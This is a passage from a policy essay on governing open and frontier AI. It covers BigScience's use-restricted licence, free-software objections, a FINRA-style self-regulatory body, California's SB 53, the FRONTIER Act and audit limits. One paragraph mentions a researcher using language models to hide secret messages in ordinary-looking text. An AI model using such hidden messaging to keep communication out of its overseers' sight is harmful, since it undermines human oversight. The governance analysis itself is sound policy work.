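It is also unclear who would handle the complaint. The licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, but the project never became a legal entity and had no budget for lawyers. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post about a later version of the licence, explains that only the owner of the intellectual property can sue by default, and that might be the original contributors or the firm that adapted the model. The patient would have to argue that the licence was meant to protect people like them. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit,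 made a similar argument about a different licence when it sued Vizio for source code after buying some of the company's televisions.

A contributor who sued would need to show that the clinic had infringed a right they owned or broken a contract with them. Pistilli and colleagues note that the law on this varies between countries and between American states. If the contributor won, a court might order the clinic to stop or to pay damages. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but that wouldn't work on a copy stored on the clinic's own machines. The licence describes its copyright permission as irrevocable and has no clause that ends it for misuse, though a court might find that the permission never covered a forbidden use.

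The software firm could act fastest, because it had to include the restrictions in its contract with the clinic and so could cancel the contract. But the clinic is its customer, and the firm probably broke the licence itself by selling a health chatbot. A medical regulator or an ordinary negligence claim would probably help the patient more than the licence would.

The people behind these licences knew that enforcement would be difficult. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which made the case for the licences, warned that developers who adopt them must be prepared to enforce them. In the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide to the later version, the licence's designers leave enforcement to each licensor's discretion. They argue that the possibility of enforcement deters misuse even when nobody is enforcing the restrictions.

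This is plausible for a large company with a legal department. For example, the *BigScience RAIL Guide* from SK Telecom, a South Korean company, explains the forbidden uses to its developers and tells them to consult the company's open-source office before building a service on a language model. It is less plausible for a fraudster, who has no such office and little reason to expect a lawsuit.

### The free-software objection

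Campaigners for free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share, object to these restrictions on principle because they count the freedom to run a program for any purpose as the first of four essential freedoms. GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* argues that restrictions would achieve little and could wreck the free-software community, and points out that laws against crimes such as fraud apply regardless of the licence. Restrictions could also be impractical, since if every developer banned different things, someone who combined ten programs would have to obey ten lists.

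The Free Software Foundation renewed criticism of Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) in April 2026. *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) summarises its position that any licence denying users their freedom is "by definition nonfree and unethical". The foundation also argued that restrictions keep people from using a program for the common good, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical*.

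In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public thread that yjernite opened, a researcher described a problem with the licence. They used language models to hide secret messages in ordinary-looking text, which they said could one day help people get round censorship. The licence requires users to label machine-written text, and a label would defeat the purpose. A BigScience member thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the problem with others.

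Supporters of the licences reply that anyone with a harmless but forbidden use can ask the licensor for an exemption. That could work if the licensor is a company or a university, but it works badly with hundreds of former volunteers, because nobody clearly has the authority to grant an exemption.

The reply about existing law is stronger. BigScience released BLOOM before the European Union had passed its AI Act, and some of the uses its licence forbade were probably legal in many countries. A licence at least lets builders tell honest users what they consider dangerous while legislators catch up. But the free-software campaigners are right that a licence does little to stop dishonest users, so a developer who thinks a model could cause a catastrophe should not rely on one to make releasing it safe.

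### What was left by 2026

BigScience held its last workshop in May 2022 and released BLOOM that July. Some members went on to related projects, including BigCode, which built models for writing software. The restrictions in BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* license come mainly from BigScience's approach.

Companies also adopted use restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) lists them in the licences for Meta's Llama 2 and for Falcon, another open model. Other developers did not restrict use. FOSS Force notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, chose the MIT licence, which allows any use and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Someone who dislikes BLOOM's restrictions can therefore pick a model without them.

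In Common Voice, a community effort that is still active, volunteers donate recordings of their speech in many languages, and anyone may use them to build AI systems. Garrido-Merchán considers it one of the clearest examples of people producing AI training data together. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, started the project, so here too the volunteers depend on an institution.

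### What a community can keep control of

Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy of June 2026 pairs each of five shared resources with each of Ostrom's eight principles and rates how well AI institutions are developed for each of the 40 pairs. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. They are lowest for energy use and for penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence. Penalties rate low because most AI communities can only exclude an offender or do nothing.

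The taxonomy also helps to separate what a community can go on governing from what it can't:

| Resource | What the community can decide | Where its control weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which sources to include, on what terms, and what to remove | Old copies can circulate for years |
| Benchmarks and shared tools | What to measure, and when to retire a test that models have already seen | Rich companies can use them without helping to maintain them |
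| Pooled computing | Who gets time and for what, if the users run it | Public agencies usually make these decisions |
| Model weights | Whether to release them, when, and under what licence | Almost completely, once people have downloaded them |

Data, benchmarks and tools need constant upkeep, which gives the people who maintain them some lasting influence. A benchmark becomes useless if nobody replaces the questions that have leaked into training data. Pooled computing is even easier to control, because a machine's operator can cut off a user. But a downloaded model keeps working without help from the people who built it.

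Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM highly for having clear boundaries. That rating fits the project, which knew who its members were, but not the model, which anyone can download. The Alanya fishers could exclude a cheat from the next lottery, while BigScience has nothing to withhold from someone who already has the weights. It could have kept the weights private and let people use BLOOM only through a website, where an operator could block misuse. But somebody would have had to pay for the computers and run them indefinitely, and researchers could not have studied the model as freely.

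Garrido-Merchán also argues that AI commons last longer when they cover several resources at once, and uses BLOOM as an example. But BigScience lasted little more than a year and used borrowed computing, so although BLOOM shows that a community can build a large model, it doesn't show that a community can keep building them.

### Does wider participation amount to consent?

BigScience partly answers the objection that AI builders act without the public's consent. Hundreds of people from 38 countries contributed, and the organisers sought out advocacy groups, national libraries and researchers in under-represented regions while they were still defining the project's goals. Speakers of a language had some say in how the model represented it, which few companies offer.

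But the participants had chosen themselves. They needed spare time, an interest in AI and usually good English, and most of those who answered the survey had a background in computer science. Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that the participants represented only a small part of the world's cultures and social settings, and that rules based on their values alone could favour their own interests. They tried to correct for this with international human rights agreements, which are a sensible check on a group's blind spots but don't give people outside the group a vote.

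The participants also joined after the founders had made the biggest decision, to train a very large language model. They could shape how BigScience built it, and the charter let them object to its values, but people who thought nobody should build such a model were unlikely to volunteer. People whom BLOOM might harm, such as targets of harassment campaigns, had no formal role unless they joined.

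Wider participation is therefore better at improving decisions than at authorising them. A Yoruba speaker can spot bad Yoruba data without representing other Yoruba speakers. The residents who reviewed Harvard's plans for genetic research in 1976 had a stronger claim to speak for the public, because an elected city council had appointed them and could turn their advice into law. An open project could come closer to that kind of authority by letting a panel chosen by a public body decide whether to release the model. The panel would have to meet before the release, because the model could not be recalled afterwards.

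## Securities dealers, and proposals to supervise AI self-regulation

BigScience had no one to enforce its licence. American securities dealers, who trade shares and bonds for their customers and themselves, have an organisation of their own that can fine them or put them out of business. Congress gave it that power, and a federal agency supervises it. Thomas (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI developers in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

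### How the dealers came to police themselves

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929. The agency could watch the stock exchanges fairly easily, because they already had rules and officials. But thousands of dealers traded by telephone outside the exchanges, from offices all over the country, and the SEC was too small to inspect them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations that would write and enforce standards under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered as one the next year.

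William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC at the time, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Membership was voluntary at first, but members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts they gave each other, so a dealer who stayed out had to buy at the public price. That made it hard to earn a living by reselling. Congress strengthened the SEC's power over the association's rules in 1975 and required nearly all dealers to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) in 1983. In 2007 the association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed its member firms to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

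FINRA now oversees more than 3,000 firms. According to Thomas, industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Thomas also says the SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

### One rule and one violation

Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which Thomas says often takes a few months.

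Making a rule can take much longer than the SEC's review of it. Brokers sometimes suspected that a swindler was behind an elderly customer's request to withdraw money, but a firm that delayed the payment risked breaking other rules. In October 2015 FINRA asked for comments on a draft rule that would let firms delay such payments. It filed a revised version with the SEC a year later, and the SEC approved it in February 2017 after another round of comments. The rule took effect in February 2018, more than two years after the first draft, though the SEC's review took less than four months.

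FINRA enforces its rules by inspecting firms, monitoring trades and investigating complaints. A firm accused of a violation can settle or defend itself before a panel, which usually consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal the panel's decision within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

In 2018, Alpine Securities, a small firm in Salt Lake City, began charging customers $5,000 a month to keep an account. FINRA brought a case in 2019, and in 2022 a panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and securities. The panel expelled Alpine and ordered it to repay about $2.3 million. Alpine appealed, which put the expulsion on hold.

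Most cases end in a settlement. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers over failings that included misleading information and system outages. It was the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed. In a typical recent year, FINRA's fines total tens of millions of dollars, and it suspends or bars hundreds of people. A frontier developer could easily afford fines on that scale. The most serious threat to a broker is losing the right to work in the industry.

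### Captured by its members

Dealers on Nasdaq used to quote prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar (12.5 cents). In 1994 economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many popular shares almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $125 more than if competition had narrowed the gap to 12.5 cents.

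The dealers' association both owned and policed Nasdaq. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had failed to enforce its rules and that dealers had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend an additional $100 million over five years on oversight, and the SEC required it to give the public more seats on its boards. As with Responsible Care, outsiders had exposed the problem, using data that anyone could study.

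Government supervision did not prevent the worst failure either. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud from a firm that belonged to the association, and neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered it before it collapsed in December 2008, although the SEC had received detailed warnings. FINRA later set up an office for whistleblowers. Thomas argues that a fraudster can hide more easily among thousands of dealers than among a dozen AI companies. However, Madoff had chaired Nasdaq, and his standing in the industry probably helped him avoid suspicion, while every member of an AI organisation would be at least as prominent.

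Thomas points out that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and found that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. This is useful evidence, though the SEC helps run the system it was judging.

### Can a private body use public power?

American courts have held that Congress can't give government power to a private organisation unless a public agency stays in control. Alpine used this principle against FINRA. While Alpine's appeal was still pending, FINRA accused the firm of continuing to break the rules and tried to expel it through a faster procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not do this until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion could put Alpine out of business before anyone in government had looked at the matter. The court did not stop FINRA's other work, and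 in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

An AI organisation would probably face the same limit. It could investigate a developer and recommend closing it down, but the government would have to be able to review the decision before it took effect. Suspending one model for a few weeks might be easier to defend, since the developer would survive. The law would still need to provide a very fast review, because a dangerous model could do a lot of harm during an ordinary appeal.

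FINRA's private status also weakens the rights of people it investigates. FINRA can bar a broker who refuses to answer questions, and the constitutional protection against self-incrimination generally doesn't apply. Thomas suggests that Congress could write similar protections into the law creating a new organisation.

### An AI version of FINRA

Thomas, a Harvard law student writing for the website Lawfare, wants Congress to set up a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The thresholds could depend on computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing association, as the SRO.

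The forum would need legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Thomas notes that every major developer except xAI already belonged to it. Compulsory membership would therefore bring in xAI, but its more important effect would be to stop members from leaving when a rule became expensive to follow.

Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors the agency had approved. Safety researchers on loan from the developers could help write the technical rules. Fees would let the forum pay market salaries, as INPO does in the nuclear industry. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties.

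In Thomas's example, a developer's new model scores above a set threshold on a test for biological risk, so the forum's rules require more tests before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model without finishing the process, the forum can suspend the model and fine the company. The agency could sue if the forum did nothing.

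This would address the main weakness of voluntary safety frameworks, because a developer could no longer get ahead by skipping a test that its rivals had to run. Companies could also agree on a minimum testing period without fear of antitrust law, since Congress would have authorised them to make such rules. Thomas concludes that no developer would lose out by investing in safety, but this is true only of investments the rules require, and only among developers that American law can reach. A company that did more than the rules required would still bear the extra cost.

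Many campaigners don't want companies to write the rules at all. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, argued that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety. Thomas answers that companies already shape policy through private lobbying, whereas an SRO would have to propose its rules in public and the government could change them. This is a good answer to the objection that companies would have final control over the rules. But whoever writes the first draft still has an advantage, because an agency can more easily spot a bad rule than notice that a necessary one is missing.

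### California's law turns promises into duties

An SRO would give companies a shared set of rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead makes each large developer follow the safety framework it wrote. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results trigger safeguards, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it makes sure staff follow the framework. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

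A company can break the law by failing to publish or report what it must, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or not following its own framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For example, if a framework says that outside experts will test every model for biological risks before release, releasing a model without those tests would be a violation. It would be legal if the framework said only that the company "may" consult experts.

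The law still improves on a voluntary promise, because a court can decide what the promise means. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI interpreted its own wording and cleared itself. Under SB 53, the attorney general could challenge such an interpretation. Much depends on how the state applies the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

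### Licensed verifiers

A company can obey SB 53 and still have a poor framework. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield support, tries to fix this by adding minimum requirements and outside judges. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
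|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has begun training a model that uses more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

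The auditor checks whether a company follows its framework. The verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time, judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Responsible Care's auditors never had to make that judgment.

But the bill's definition of "good enough" is awkward. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could claim that its model will help cure cancer, and the verifier would have to weigh that against a small chance of mass death, with no agreed way to do so. The tiers also have a gap, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would escape the upper ones, however capable its models were.

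A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk could not stop a release itself. It would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a fresh finding. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so federal intervention would depend on one cabinet member. Trump's opposition to restrictions suggests that his appointee might be slow to use the power.

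Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, which is much tougher than California's flat maximum, but a single violation would have to continue for more than six years to reach the $2.4 billion penalty needed in the earlier free-rider example. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days, and a deliberate violation would be a crime. The bill is therefore much better at deterring open defiance than carelessness.

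Fathom (2026), Freedman's organisation, calls the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Freedman and Hadfield prefer verifiers independent of the developers to an industry-run body, and they hope a market for verification will attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Hadfield had earlier developed a similar idea, regulatory markets, with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

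Three months before the bill appeared, Thomas wrote that such schemes would duplicate work, because the government would have to run its own tests to know whether the private verifiers were any good. He also criticised a Californian bill, SB 813, for making verification voluntary and giving developers no direct part in setting standards. His complaint about voluntary verification doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act, which makes verification compulsory for the largest developers.

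A market could also reward leniency, because if developers choose their verifiers, a strict one may lose business to a more lenient rival. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be much like FINRA, except that it would discipline the auditors rather than the companies they audit.

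Verifiers also need records to check. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen. An auditor who arrives in December can't easily judge a decision made in March if nobody wrote down the reasons for it.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on June 2, seven weeks before Congress received the FRONTIER Act. The plan proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts the common features of the state laws and then stops states from regulating the same risks. Large developers would have to undergo a yearly independent audit, protect whistleblowers and improve the security of model weights.

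The plan centers on a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models by agreement with developers, would carry it out once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

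OpenAI writes that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. Yet under this plan the company would still make the most important decision, whether to release a model. Still, developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded, and few would want to launch a model that the government had just called dangerous. A deadline also prevents an understaffed agency from delaying useful products indefinitely.

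The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, observes that the requirement would work only as well as CAISI's capacity allowed. If five developers submitted models in the same month and CAISI had enough staff to evaluate only two, the other three could launch unevaluated. An administration that disliked the law could therefore weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget, without asking Congress to repeal it.

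The other main concern in the critique is that for a time there might be neither working state laws nor a working federal system. Congress can block state laws the day it passes a bill, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and it would take years to build up enough qualified assessors. The FRONTIER Act carries a similar risk because it gives officials 180 days to write the main rules, and reliable tests may not exist by then.

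Anthropic published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. The proposals differ most in who could say no:

| | Thomas's SRO | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The industry body, with government approval | Each developer, above a federal minimum | Each developer, within a federal law |
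| Who checks | The industry body or outside auditors | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | CAISI and private auditors |
| Cost of a breach | Fines, suspension of a model or, in extreme cases, closure | Usually up to $1 million a day | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts |
| Who can change the rules | The industry body, subject to the agency | Developers for their own frameworks, officials for the minimum | Developers for their own frameworks, Congress for the law |
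| Who can stop a release | The industry body, or the agency through a court | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | Only the developer |

### Where the federal bills stand

None of these plans is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five original co-sponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would bar states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and it targets SB 53 and the laws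 in New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children.

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven got through committee over the summer, but as of mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, three House members announced plans for a broad safety law (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

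Thomas thinks an SRO could break the deadlock. Companies want one national standard and safety campaigners want enforceable rules, so each side could give the other what it wants. This bargain seems harder to strike than he expects, because the campaigners' letter to Congress asked it both to let states go further than federal law and to keep companies from writing the rules.

### A dozen companies and too few inspectors

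FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms without disturbing the market. Thomas expects a self-regulatory organisation for AI to have perhaps a dozen members. Closing one of the largest would cut off millions of customers and possibly parts of the government, so the threat of expulsion would not be very credible. A threat to suspend a single model would be more credible, since customers could usually go back to an older one.

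A small membership also gives each company more influence. Thomas wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in. But a few companies are much easier to watch than thousands. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of verifiers.

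AI also changes faster than securities trading. An SRO could update a test immediately and let the agency object later, which is probably the best feature of Thomas's plan. This power would help less with a disputed rule, as FINRA's two years of work on elderly customers shows. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they recommend continuous monitoring and new reviews after major changes.

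Freedman and Hadfield say the necessary talent already exists in organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, in cybersecurity companies and in large audit firms. Brundage and colleagues are less confident, and call for rapid growth in the number of auditors without a loss of quality. They also define four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor can establish without relying on the company's word. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. A law can therefore require audits now, but those audits would not reliably detect a company determined to deceive its auditors.

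Technology could eventually help. For example, a secure part of a computer chip could produce a signed statement of which model is running, so that a developer could not get approval for one model and secretly use another. But somebody has to check the signature and vouch for the system. *Beyond Training* rates 20 methods of governing AI and concludes that voluntary self-regulation alone can't support three methods of this kind, because they need a trusted outside authority. Self-regulation had a clear advantage only in getting developers to make their models' written reasoning visible.

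This finding doesn't count against Thomas's proposal, since his supervising agency could appoint such an authority. Licensed verifiers could also do the job. But neither could oversee how someone uses a model with public weights on their own computer.
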